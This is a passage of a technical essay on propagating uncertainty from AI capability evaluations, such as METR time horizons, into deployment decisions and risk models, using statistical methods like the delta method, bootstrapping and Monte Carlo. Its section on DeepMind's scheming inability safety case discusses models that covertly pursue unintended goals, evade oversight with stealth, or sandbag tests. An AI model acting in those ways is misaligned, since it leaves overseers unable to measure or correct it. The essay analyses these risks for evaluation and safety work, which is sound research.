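Kwa, Barry and Moss agree that the random-task horizon is the one that matters in practice, but they disagree about whether METR computes it. Moss first took METR's figure to be the typical horizon. Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given recorded length, including the hard ones, and never calculates an average difficulty. Barry added that the slope of METR's curve therefore already reflects the spread in difficulty. Moss accepted that METR's figure isn't the typical horizon but doubted that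 it is the random-task horizon either, since METR doesn't explicitly average over tasks.

Kwa and Barry seem to be right about this. A curve fitted to raw successes and failures estimates the average success rate at each task length, provided the logistic shape is roughly correct. If it isn't, the 80% point could still be wrong.

Kwa and Barry also doubt Moss's estimate of the random-task horizon. For the strongest system in Moss's original data, Kwa read off a typical horizon of 110 minutes and a random-task horizon of 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. He expected the random-task horizon to be longer than METR's, because noise in the task lengths makes METR's curve too shallow. Barry's own Bayesian model supports this. He suspects that Moss's model treats errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, because it uses a single spread for timed and untimed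 tasks.

That may be only part of the explanation. In Moss's model, one standard deviation of difficulty has the same effect as making a task 4.7 times as long. Suppose a system always completed tasks below a certain difficulty and never completed harder ones. Its typical 80% horizon would then equal its 50% horizon, and its random-task horizon would be shorter by a factor of $4.7^{0.84} \approx 3.7$, because 80% of a normal distribution lies below 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. A more gradual curve makes the factor smaller. The spread in difficulty alone therefore can't explain a gap of more than twenty times, so something else in the model must contribute. One candidate is the sharpness $a_j$, which varies by task. Barry points out that the calculation then has to average over sharpness as well.

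Counting how often the system passed tasks recorded as taking 5 to 10 minutes could help to settle the matter. If it passed well over 80% of its attempts, a random-task horizon of 5 minutes would be too short. Moss thinks a proper answer requires modelling the individual human times, and that with the public data the result would depend mostly on prior assumptions.

The dispute affects forecast dates less than its size suggests. A factor of 26, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 4.7 doublings, or about 20 months at 4.3 months each. Switching from typical to random tasks delays both thresholds by 20 months under the linear curve, but by only 10 to 14 months under the two accelerating curves.

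### Uncertainty about the curve itself

Bootstrapping and posterior draws show how much a forecast varies when the parameters of *one* curve vary. They don't change a straight line into a quadratic. To include the choice of curve, we can apply the law of total variance again, this time with the curve as the uncertain quantity:

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = E[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid \text{curve})] + \mathrm{Var}(E[T \mid \text{curve}]),$$

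where $T$ is the date at which the horizon reaches some threshold. The first term is the uncertainty within each curve, and the second is the disagreement between them.

If we weight the linear, quadratic and power-law curves equally and estimate each curve's variance from the width of its interval, the choice of curve matters more for forecasts further ahead. It contributes just under half of the variance for the one-month threshold and about 60% for the 125-year threshold. At 125 years, the overall standard deviation is 1.4 years, compared with about 0.9 within a typical curve.

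This calculation leaves out the saturating curve. If we give that curve a quarter of the weight, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that the horizon never reaches the threshold. The forecast then has no mean date, and a 95% interval has no upper limit.

The weights on the different curves have to come mostly from judgment. Moss compared the curves partly by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest. This tests how well a curve fits between existing data points, but reveals very little about how well it predicts beyond them. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and the data hardly changed the prior distribution for that date. More attempts at the same tasks would narrow each curve's interval but do little to show which curve is right.

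Data on stronger systems would help, but METR already considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Expert judgment can also go out of date quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher reviewed forecasts for 2026 made about a month earlier and found the ones about software engineering "much too conservative". An analyst who needs a single interval for a safety plan should therefore publish the date each curve gives and the weights used to combine them, so that others can redo the calculation with their own weights.

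## What happens to the uncertainty when a capability estimate supports a deployment decision?

After testing, a developer has to turn a range of plausible capabilities into a single choice: release the system, release it with restrictions, or wait. In an inability argument, the developer does this by comparing the capability estimate with a limit and, if the estimate is lower, claiming that the risk is acceptable.

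Evaluators often publish an interval with their capability estimate. Comparing the estimate with the limit replaces the estimate and its interval with a pass or fail, and the rest of the argument uses only that result. A system just below the limit passes in the same way as one far below it. People may drop the interval even before the comparison. Thomas Kwa of METR writes that many people overstate the precision of METR's time horizons.

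### A narrow pass

In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any system with a horizon above a hypothetical limit of 8 hours (480 minutes). The point estimate is below the limit, but the interval extends above it, to over 12 hours.

To get a probability from the interval, assume that the logarithm of the true horizon has a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of 320. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is

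$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(729/170)}{3.92} \approx 0.37.$$

The limit is $\ln(480/320)/0.37 \approx 1.09$ standard deviations above the estimate, so the true horizon has about a 14% chance of exceeding it.

This calculation treats a bootstrap interval as a posterior distribution, which is reasonable only if the analyst knew little about the horizon beforehand. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. METR's interval extends further above the estimate than below it, even on a logarithmic scale. If we take the standard deviation from the upper half alone, the chance rises to one in six. If we instead centre the distribution on the middle of the interval rather than on the estimate, the chance rises to one in five.

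On METR's earlier, smaller set of tasks, the same system had a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. This wider interval implies a 21% chance of exceeding the limit, compared with 14% for the later result. Someone who saw only the two estimates would think the earlier result implied the lower chance, because its estimate is further below the limit.

The 320-minute figure also predates a correction. METR meant to choose the curve that made the test results most likely, but its code also penalised steep slopes. This made every curve slightly too shallow and lengthened the 50% horizons of strong systems. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, the horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would bring Claude Opus 4.5's horizon to 256 minutes. If the interval shrank in proportion, the chance of exceeding 8 hours would be about 5%. The one-in-seven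 figure therefore illustrates the method and shouldn't be used as a current assessment of the system.

The original interval couldn't have revealed this mistake, because every bootstrap sample was fitted with the same faulty procedure. The interval also leaves out most of the effect of errors in the task lengths.

The 8-hour limit is also uncertain, and a verdict of "below 8 hours" leaves out both this uncertainty and that of the capability estimate. Suppose the people who chose the limit are 95% confident that the level that is actually dangerous lies between 4 and 16 hours. That adds a second standard deviation of about 0.35 on the logarithmic scale. Combining it with the 0.37 from the January estimate gives 0.51, which raises the chance that the system is above the dangerous level from 14% to 21%.

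### How large a chance is tolerable?

Let $p$ be the chance that a system is above the limit. Let $R$ be the cost of releasing a system that is above it, and $H$ the cost of holding back one that is below it. Releasing the system has an expected cost of $pR$, while holding it back has an expected cost of $(1-p)H$. Release is the cheaper choice when

$$p < \frac{H}{H + R}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should release the system whenever $p$ is below 50%. In the example, $p$ is below 50% exactly when the point estimate is below the limit. So a developer who decides by comparing a point estimate with a limit implicitly treats a dangerous release as no worse than an unnecessary delay.

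If a dangerous release is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer can tolerate at most a 5% chance that the system is dangerous, and if it is 99 times as bad, at most 1%. If the chance is one in seven, the developer should hold the system back when a dangerous release is more than about six times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

The losses from a delay or a cyberattack are hard to estimate. A delay mostly hurts the developer and its customers, while a cyberattack mostly hurts its victims, so a developer that counts only its own losses will accept too high a chance of exceeding the limit.

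Barrett and colleagues write that the required confidence should rise with the amount of harm a system could do. Car and aircraft makers have standards that specify how much safety work each level of risk requires, but AI developers have no such standard and must decide for themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes setting the criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses the risk. The order matters because a developer that sets these criteria after seeing the test result can always choose ones that permit release.

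### From a passed test to a claim of acceptable risk

Barrett and colleagues examined a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The two supporting claims are that the system would not help attackers with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. None of the three claims includes a score, an interval or a probability. Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports the claim about new attacks directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is sufficient.

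To judge confidence in the template, Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and assessing how far to trust them. It requires the developer to look for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. Assessors can then assign a probability to each component of the argument and combine the probabilities into a confidence in the top claim.

Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of combining them on a small part of the case with seven components, all of which had to be true. One multiplies the seven probabilities. The other adds up the doubts, so that seven components at 99% leave a total doubt of 7%. For 95% confidence overall, the two methods require each component to have a probability of

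$$0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - \frac{0.05}{7} \approx 0.993.$$

Both methods require a probability of 99.3% for each of the seven components. Barrett and colleagues suspect that developers would struggle to reach this, especially for judgments about future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. If each of the seven had a probability of 95%, multiplying the probabilities would give 70% overall, and adding up the doubts would leave 65%.

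Multiplying the confidence in each component assumes that the components fail independently. Subtracting the sum of the doubts about each component from 100% gives a lower limit on overall confidence that holds even if they don't. If the seven components could be false only because of one flaw that would make them all false, 95% confidence in each would mean 95% confidence overall.

Suppose one component is "the system's capability is below the limit", and the test leaves a 14% chance that this is false. Confidence in the top claim can't exceed 86%, even if the other six components are certain. But the assessors can only account for the 14% if the evaluators report it. If the evaluators report only a pass, the assessors may well enter 99%.

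A developer could also weaken the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that "the probability of damage above $X billion is no more than Z%". The second is easier to be confident in. It can also account for the first-stage error, because a wider range of plausible capabilities changes Z.

### DeepMind's scheming inability case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A team led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months reviewing the safety case and published the results as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

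DeepMind argues that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. It would need to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans can, which DeepMind calls top human-level stealth. It would also need situational awareness, or a working knowledge of itself and its circumstances. DeepMind says the model's results on test tasks show that it doesn't have both.

For each ability, the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be from a model without the ability than from a model with it. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that matters to the decision, that it lacks such stealth in actual use. They reached the same judgments about situational awareness. They gave no numbers because the probabilities would be very subjective and the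 pieces of evidence overlap.

A failed test might only weakly support the claim that a model lacks an ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the model lacks it. A model without the ability would fail the test 95% of the time. A model with it would still fail 50% of the time, either because the test is too narrow or because the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). A failed test then multiplies the odds by $0.95/0.50 = 1.9$, to 7.6 to 1, which raises the reviewer's confidence only from 80% to 88%.

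If the reviewer then counts a second, nearly identical test as independent evidence, the reviewer's confidence rises to 94%, although they have learned almost nothing new. The actual reviewers thought DeepMind's stealth tests were less independent than you would expect from their number.

A similar problem arises in estimating the chance that the model has both abilities. If each has a 12% chance of being present, independently of the other, the chance of both is 1.4%. But sandbagging could hide both at once, and the chance could then be as high as 12%. DeepMind's argument combines a verdict that the model lacks one ability with a verdict that it lacks the other, and these verdicts would be the same whether the chance of both was 1.4% or 12%.

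The reviewers also questioned the limit. DeepMind set it at top human-level stealth, reasoning that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy and offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million within 45 minutes.

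Only the CrowdStrike incident meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at losses of $1 billion. (DeepMind's case doesn't define it.) Both incidents were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how often deliberate sabotage would succeed. But they show that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls without any stealth. If severe harm requires less stealth than DeepMind assumes, the model is closer to the limit than it appears, even though its test results are the same.

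DeepMind listed several ways its argument could fail but still expected the conclusion to hold in the near future. According to the reviewers, it neither quantified these risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the safety case contributed to the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only exploratory research. They judged it by the standard of a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They also had little contact with DeepMind, which may have unpublished analyses that answer some of their objections.

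A developer may also give its safety case to a customer. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that must judge the risk of scheming in an AI coding agent it wants to use. They propose that the decision-maker write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. They also ask for a list of the safety case's simplifications, with reasons why each is "true enough" for the decision. Treating a capability estimate as exact would be one such simplification, and it is true enough when the estimate is far below the limit, but not when the limit is only 1.5 times the estimate.

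### When a safety margin is enough

A developer might object that no calculation is needed, because a sensible limit already includes a safety margin. This is a good objection if the margin is large.

In August 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. Based partly on this, it concluded that further incremental development was unlikely to pose a risk through either greatly speeding up AI research or rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire resources and keep themselves running without human help. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also cites an automated review of the model's reasoning, which suggested that the model was not deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about possible sources of misleading results.

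METR made the same argument about a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and described the margin in more detail. The new model's estimated horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. METR considers even a 20-hour horizon too short for either kind of catastrophe. Twenty hours is 7.4 times the estimate, or about five standard deviations above it on the lognormal reading. Even if the true standard deviation were twice as large, the chance of exceeding 20 hours would be only about 0.5%, so treating this model's estimate as exact does no harm.

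But METR also wanted its conclusion to cover the models OpenAI might build over the following six months. It resampled its data to get many pairs of a starting horizon and a growth rate, and used each pair to project the horizon forward. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before the release. For each date, it took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

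The 20-hour limit is 1.5 times that projection. The invented 8-hour limit was also 1.5 times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, and the chance of exceeding it was one in seven. METR's margin is much safer because the projection already allows for error in the horizon and in the growth rate. Fewer than one in forty of the projections exceed 20 hours. We therefore can't judge a margin without knowing which errors the underlying figure already includes.

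If the uncertainty is lognormal, the limit must be at least $e^{z\sigma}$ times the estimate, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the tolerable chance. The table applies this to the 8-hour limit, using the standard deviations from METR's two intervals for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Tolerable chance of exceeding 8 hours | Longest estimate that passes, with the January 2026 interval | Longest estimate that passes, with the earlier interval |
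|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 h 58 min | 3 h 36 min |
| 5% | 4 h 21 min | 2 h 52 min |
| 1% | 3 h 22 min | 1 h 52 min |
| 0.1% | 2 h 32 min | 1 h 10 min |

If a developer tolerates a 1% chance that the true capability exceeds the limit, the limit has to be at least 2.4 times the estimate with the newer interval and 4.3 times with the older, wider one. A developer that requires a factor of three for every system is therefore too strict when the test is precise and too lenient when it is imprecise.

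A later revision to GPT-5's estimate was a small test of this. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimate rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, which was still within the original interval of 68 to 281 minutes. A margin based on that interval would have covered the increase, but a flat 50% margin would have been slightly too small.

Even a well-sized margin covers only the errors considered when setting it. METR's projection assumes no sudden break in the trend, and its assessment relies on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. By March 2026, METR had measured a horizon of almost 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that the worst-case projection of 13 hours 25 minutes was not especially pessimistic, though it doesn't refute the projection, which was for OpenAI's models.

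METR gives no checkable margin for the final step in its argument, from a horizon below 20 hours to a "very low" risk. It bases this step on experience that AI agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. For example, agents that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. This is a good reason to expect benchmarks to overstate practical ability, but METR doesn't estimate by how much.

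In 2026, METR began to ask different questions. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing whether AI agents inside a company could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up the company's progress. The answer to the first question depends on oversight as well as on the agents' capabilities.

### What expert judgment covers

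The experts who supply the second stage of a risk model probably don't allow for an unreliable test in their ranges, because researchers present the AI system's capability to them as a fact. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* gives an example in which researchers tell an expert that an AI system can solve "Unbreakable", one of the Cybench puzzles. The expert then raises by 5% the probability that an attacker succeeds in creating malware. The expert may be unsure what solving the puzzle implies about real malware, but has no reason to doubt that the system can solve it.

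Murray and colleagues ask experts for more detail in their larger cyber models. For each risk factor at each capability level, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The researchers fit a probability distribution to each set of answers. They then repeatedly pick an expert at random, draw a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculate the loss. The results reflect both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreements between experts.

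All of these distributions depend on the capability level, which the main results fix at a single value. The results therefore leave out any error in that level, which would affect the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage at once.

Suppose each of these four factors rises by half with every step up in capability, so the loss rises by a factor of $1.5^4 \approx 5$. Suppose also that the test result is right with a probability of 50%, one step too low with 25%, and one step too high with 25%. The expected loss is then

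$$0.25 \times \frac{1}{5.06} + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 5.06 \approx 1.8$$

times the loss at the fixed level. If each factor had an independent error of the same size, the expected loss would be only about 1.2 times as high. Wider ranges for the separate factors therefore don't make up for the missing error in capability.

Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for most scenarios, and these experts sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable system. Averaging over neighbouring capability levels could then lower the expected loss for no good reason, so the second stage would need to be fixed before averaging.

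Some human experts may widen their ranges because they distrust benchmarks, but the results suggest they would do so unevenly. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave the same estimates for every benchmark task linked to a particular risk factor, as if capability made no difference to that factor.

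An analyst who receives only the final ranges can't tell how much of their width comes from the test's error, so adding a distribution over capability might count the same uncertainty twice. Experts who aren't told the test's standard error can't allow for it correctly either, and would presumably give the same ranges for a score from 40 puzzles as for the same score from 400. It would be better for the experts to treat the stated capability as exact and for the analyst to put the test's error into the model's capability input, where others can see and change it.

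## How can formulas and resampling carry the uncertainty forward?

An analyst can put a test's error into a risk model in several ways. The choice depends mostly on whether the first stage supplies the raw test results, posterior draws, a standard error, or only a score.

### The delta method

With an estimate $\hat x$ and a standard error $s$, the quickest option is the delta method, which treats the second model $g$ as a straight line near the estimate:

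1. Find the slope of $g$ at $\hat x$, either by calculus or by changing the input slightly and recording how much the prediction changes.
2. Multiply the squared standard error by the squared slope:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g(x)) \approx g'(\hat x)^2\, s^2.$$

3. Add the variance from the residual noise and from the second model's fitted parameters.

In the worked example, the slope is 5 and the standard error is 1, so step 2 gives 25, the same first-stage term as before. If several inputs are uncertain, step 2 multiplies the two slopes for each pair of inputs by the covariance of their errors, then adds the results over all pairs. The analyst then needs the covariances as well as the standard errors.

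People who calibrate instruments call step 2 the law of propagation of uncertainty. According to JCGM's *Supplement 1 to the GUM* (2008), an international guideline on measurement uncertainty, the law applies to any linear model, but it applies to a curved model only if the terms that the straight-line approximation leaves out are negligible.

In risk models they often aren't. Take the earlier system whose log-odds of causing harm are estimated at −4, with a standard error of 1.5. The slope of a logistic curve is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.018 here, so the delta method gives the risk a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The 95% interval then runs from −3.4% to 7.0%, although a risk can't be negative. The actual standard deviation is about 7.3 points, because the curve gets much steeper above the estimate. Adding the next term of the approximation, which allows for curvature, raises the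 delta method's estimate to only 3.8 points.

A quick check would have caught this. Moving the log-odds down by one standard error lowers the risk by 1.4 points, while moving them up by the same amount raises it by 5.8 points. The delta method assumes that both changes are 2.6 points.

Often there is an easy repair, which is to do the calculation on a scale where the model is straight. On the log-odds scale, the 95% interval is −4 ± 2.94. Converting its ends into probabilities gives a range of 0.1% to 26% for the risk. (The average risk is still 4.4%, and has to come from averaging over the curve.)

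The delta method fails worst where the slope is zero. JCGM works through a calibration problem in which the output is the sum of two squared quantities, $X_1^2 + X_2^2$, both estimated at zero with a standard error of 0.005. Both slopes are zero there, so the delta method gives an output of exactly zero with no uncertainty. The correct mean and standard deviation are both 50 millionths. Including curvature gives the right standard deviation, but a normal distribution centered at zero with that standard deviation puts half of its probability below zero, and the output can't be negative.

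In another of JCGM's examples, the calibration of a 100-gram weight, the slopes for three air and metal densities are zero at their best estimates. The delta method therefore leaves out the uncertainty in these densities, and the correct standard deviation is 40% larger than the one it gives.

An inability argument with a capability threshold has the same problem. If the risk model assumes no harm below the threshold, its slope there is zero, so the delta method gives a variance of zero even when the system's estimated capability is just under the threshold.

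### The Murphy-Topel correction

The delta method as described so far deals with the new system's input. But someone also had to fit the second model, and if they fitted it to first-stage estimates, errors in the first stage have affected its parameters too. Ordinary regression software ignores this. Murphy and Topel's correction replaces the software's covariance matrix for the second model's parameters with

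$$V_2 + V_2\,(C V_1 C' - R V_1 C' - C V_1 R')\,V_2.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $V_1$ is the covariance matrix of the first model's parameters. Its diagonal holds their variances, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs.
- $V_2$ is the covariance matrix of the second model's parameters when the software treats the first-stage estimates as exact.
- $C$ measures how strongly the second fit depends on the first model's parameters. For each observation, take the log of the probability that the *second* model gives it. Find how fast this changes with each of the second model's parameters and with each of the first model's, multiply the two rates, and add up the products over all observations.
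- $R$ measures how far the errors of the two fits go together. The calculation is the same, except that the rates for the first model's parameters come from the *first* model's log-probabilities.
- A prime means that rows and columns change places.

With $q$ parameters in the first model and $p$ in the second, $C$ and $R$ have $p$ rows and $q$ columns.

For example, suppose each model has one parameter. Evaluators convert a test score $t$ into a capability $x = \theta t$, and an earlier study estimated $\theta$ as 2 with a standard error of 0.2. An analyst then fits losses $y$ to the converted scores with $y = b x + e$, and gets $b = 5$ with a reported standard error of 0.6. Here $V_2 C = b/\theta = 2.5$, so the correction adds $2.5^2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.25$ to the reported variance of $0.6^2 = 0.36$. This raises the standard error from 0.6 to 0.78.

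This makes sense because if $\theta$ is 10% too high, all the capabilities are 10% too high, so $b$ is about 10% too low, an error of 0.5. The correction uses the delta method again, but applies it to the second model's parameters instead of its predictions.

The example has no $R$ terms because the two studies used independent samples, so $R$ averages zero and the formula shortens to $V_2 + V_2 C V_1 C' V_2$. Terza (2016), in *Simpler standard errors for two-stage optimization estimators*, argues that $R$ also averages zero for a shared sample if the second stage uses maximum likelihood or nonlinear least squares, two of the most common fitting methods. That seems safe only if an observation's errors in the two models are unrelated. A system with an unusual skill, for example, might beat its predicted test score and also do more damage than predicted. An analyst who suspects this should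 calculate $R$.

The correction can be large. Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, applied it to data on 100 people who had applied for a credit card. One model estimated each applicant's probability of acceptance, and a second used this probability, along with age, income and spending, to explain how many negative reports the applicant had on file. The correction raised the standard error for the estimated probability from 3.7 to 10.8. It also roughly doubled the standard error for monthly spending, even though spending was measured rather than estimated, so the spending coefficient went from 3.4 standard errors away from zero to 1.6.

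In Terza's example on smoking and birth weight, ignoring the correction changed the test statistics by only about 9% on average. The size of the correction in one application therefore does not reliably predict its size in another.

Hardin prefers a related formula, the "sandwich" estimator, which doesn't require the models' probability distributions to be right. With this estimator, the spending coefficient in the credit card data is 2.3 standard errors from zero, which makes it significant at the usual 5% level, though it isn't with the Murphy-Topel correction. In simulations where the models were correct, both methods' confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as stated. When the size of the noise depended on one of the inputs, the Murphy-Topel variance for that input's coefficient was too small, especially in large samples.

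Neither method removes bias. If each past system's score has its own test error, the estimated slope is biased toward zero, and a corrected standard error describes only the spread around that biased slope.

#### From corrected parameters to a prediction

The corrected matrix covers only the uncertainty in the second model's parameters, so a prediction must also include the new system's input error and the residual noise. Suppose the correction doubles the variances of the line's height and slope in the worked example, from 4 and 1 to 8 and 2. An analyst who adds only the residual variance of 9 to the height variance of 8 gets a standard deviation of 4.1 and a 2.6% chance of exceeding the limit. Including the new system's input error raises the variance to $9 + 25 + 8 + 2 = 44$, the standard deviation to 6.6, and the chance to 11%.

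That sum assumes that the new system's input error is unrelated to the errors in the line, which is wrong if both depend on the same first-stage parameter. In the conversion example, overestimating $\theta$ makes the new system's estimated capability too high and $b$ too low, and the two errors cancel in the predicted loss $b\theta t$. For a system with a score of 1, adding the two variances as if the errors were independent gives 3.4 instead of the correct 1.4. The analyst therefore needs the covariance between the two models' parameters, for which Hardin and Terza both give formulas. The new system's own test error doesn't cancel, so the analyst has to add it separately.

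### Bootstrapping the whole pipeline

Few people enjoy deriving $C$ and $R$. Bellemare recommends the bootstrap as a commonly accepted and relatively easy alternative, provided it repeats both stages. For a capability test followed by a loss model, the procedure is:

1. Draw tasks at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original. Use the same drawn tasks for every system.
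2. Recalculate every system's capability score, including the new system's.
3. Draw past systems at random, again with repeats, and refit the loss model to their recalculated scores.
4. Predict the new system's loss from its recalculated score.
5. Add a residual picked at random from those of the loss model.
6. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the prediction interval.

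Using the same tasks for every system lets shared errors cancel where they should. If a draw contains many easy tasks, all the scores rise together, and the refitted line shifts to match.

The units in step 1 have to be independent. Suppose a system attempts each of 40 puzzles eight times and succeeds in 55% of its attempts. Resampling the 320 attempts as if they were unrelated gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, which is too small because a system that fails a puzzle once will probably fail it again. If it always gets the same result on a given puzzle, there are only 40 independent observations and the standard error is 7.9 points. METR resamples whole families of tasks for the same reason.

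A common shortcut keeps the scores fixed and resamples only the past systems. When those systems' tests were long enough to make their scores practically exact, as in the worked example, the shortcut includes the residual noise and the error in the line but misses the new system's test error. There, it gives a variance of about 13 instead of 39, and a 1.3% chance of exceeding the limit instead of 10%.

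The shortcut works when the past systems' scores are as noisy as the new system's and come from the same test. The residuals then already contain the test error, so the full procedure counts it twice, in steps 4 and 5. The analyst should therefore find out how precise the old scores are before choosing between the two methods.

Resampling noisy scores also makes attenuation worse. In the earlier example where test error halved a true slope of 4, each resample adds a second round of test error to the scores. The refitted slopes then centre on about 1.3, and their middle 95% may exclude even the original estimate of 2. SIMEX uses this effect to estimate and remove the bias, but the bootstrap alone does not.

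The bootstrap can also fail in a way that matters especially for inability arguments. If a system fails all 40 puzzles, it fails all 40 in every resample, so the bootstrap gives a success rate of zero with no uncertainty. If all success rates are treated as equally likely beforehand, the posterior distribution still leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is above 7%. With a 5% success rate as the threshold for concern, the bootstrap would therefore rule out a dangerous success rate that the posterior distribution still allows.

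The bootstrap is also unreliable when there are very few independent units. With seven problems, as in RE-Bench, it understates the variance of an average score by one-seventh. Resampling can't show how a system would do on a kind of problem that the seven don't include.

### Monte Carlo propagation

Monte Carlo propagation, which we used earlier to approximate the prediction formula, starts from probability distributions instead of raw data. The analyst draws a value for every uncertain input, calculates the output, and repeats this many times.

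Monte Carlo sampling doesn't use derivatives, so it works even where the function is curved or flat. In JCGM's example with two squared quantities, a million draws give the correct mean, standard deviation and interval.

The method needs a distribution for each input. JCGM assigns a normal distribution when only an estimate and a standard error are known, and a uniform distribution when only lower and upper limits are known. The choice of distribution can narrow or widen an interval. In one example, JCGM adds four inputs with uniform distributions, one of which is ten times as uncertain as the others. A normal approximation gives a 95% interval of ±19.9 for the sum, while the draws give ±17.0, because a uniform distribution has no tails.

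The draws also have to preserve correlations. When several systems share a test, each draw should be a complete set of capabilities, one for every system, taken jointly from the posterior distribution. Someone who has only a separate standard error for each system can't work out how the errors are related. JCGM suggests repeating the calculation with different trial values for an unknown correlation, and its example uses 0 and 0.9.

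Murray and colleagues draw from one expert at a time to preserve the correlations between that expert's answers. Their method leaves out year-to-year variation in losses, but they mention nested simulation as a possible extension, with an outer loop for uncertain parameters and an inner loop for chance outcomes.

The inner loop matters a lot for rare, expensive events. Suppose one round's parameters imply an average of half a successful attack per year, each causing a \$10 million loss. The expected annual loss is \$5 million, but if attacks occur independently, 61% of years have no loss, 30% have a loss of \$10 million, and 9% have a loss of \$20 million or more. Two loops are needed only to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate. For a single prediction interval, drawing one set of parameters and then one year's outcome in each round is enough.

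To include the first-stage error, an analyst would start each round of such a model by drawing a capability level. In nearly all of the nine cyber models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the distribution of expected losses widens at higher capability levels, so high-capability draws would add both larger losses and more spread.

Estimating a very small probability by simulation takes many draws. For an estimate within about 10%, the event has to occur around 100 times in the simulation. At the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, one in ten million, that takes about a billion draws. Even then, the estimate depends on the far tails of distributions that the analyst chose mainly for how well they fit the middle.

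#### Refitting the second model to each draw

The draws can be used to fit the second model as well as to make predictions, if past cases have uncertain inputs too. Villejo, Martino and Illian (2025) have uncertain inputs in *Linking Climate and Dengue in the Philippines* because the country has thousands of islands but only 57 weather stations of the kind they map. Their first model predicts temperature, humidity and rainfall everywhere, and their second relates these to the number of dengue cases in each province.

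Their "crude" method enters the average prediction for each province into the dengue model. In the alternative, they draw one complete set of weather from the climate model's posterior distribution, calculate each province's average, fit the dengue model with those averages, and save the dengue model's posterior distribution. They repeat this for many draws and average the saved distributions. The result includes both the spread within each fit and the differences between fits.

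Larin and Kowal show that this procedure biases the second model's parameters because the first-stage draws don't use the outcomes. This bias is one reason to consider a joint model.

### Multiple imputation and Rubin's rule

Thousands of draws are no trouble if the second model takes a millisecond to run. If each run takes a day, or a panel of experts, the analyst may be able to afford only five. *Multiple imputation*, which statisticians developed for surveys with missing answers, gets a variance from a small number of draws:

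1. Draw $M$ values of the unobserved quantity from its posterior distribution.
2. Run the second stage once with each value, and record the prediction and its variance.
3. Average the predictions. This is the central prediction.
4. Average the variances. Call the result $W$, for "within".
5. Calculate the variance of the $M$ predictions around their average, dividing by $M - 1$. Call it $B$, for "between".
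6. Combine them with Rubin's rule, named after the statistician Donald Rubin:

$$\text{total variance} = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right) B.$$

$W$ and $B$ estimate the two terms in the law of total variance. The extra $B/M$ accounts for the error that comes from averaging only a few predictions.

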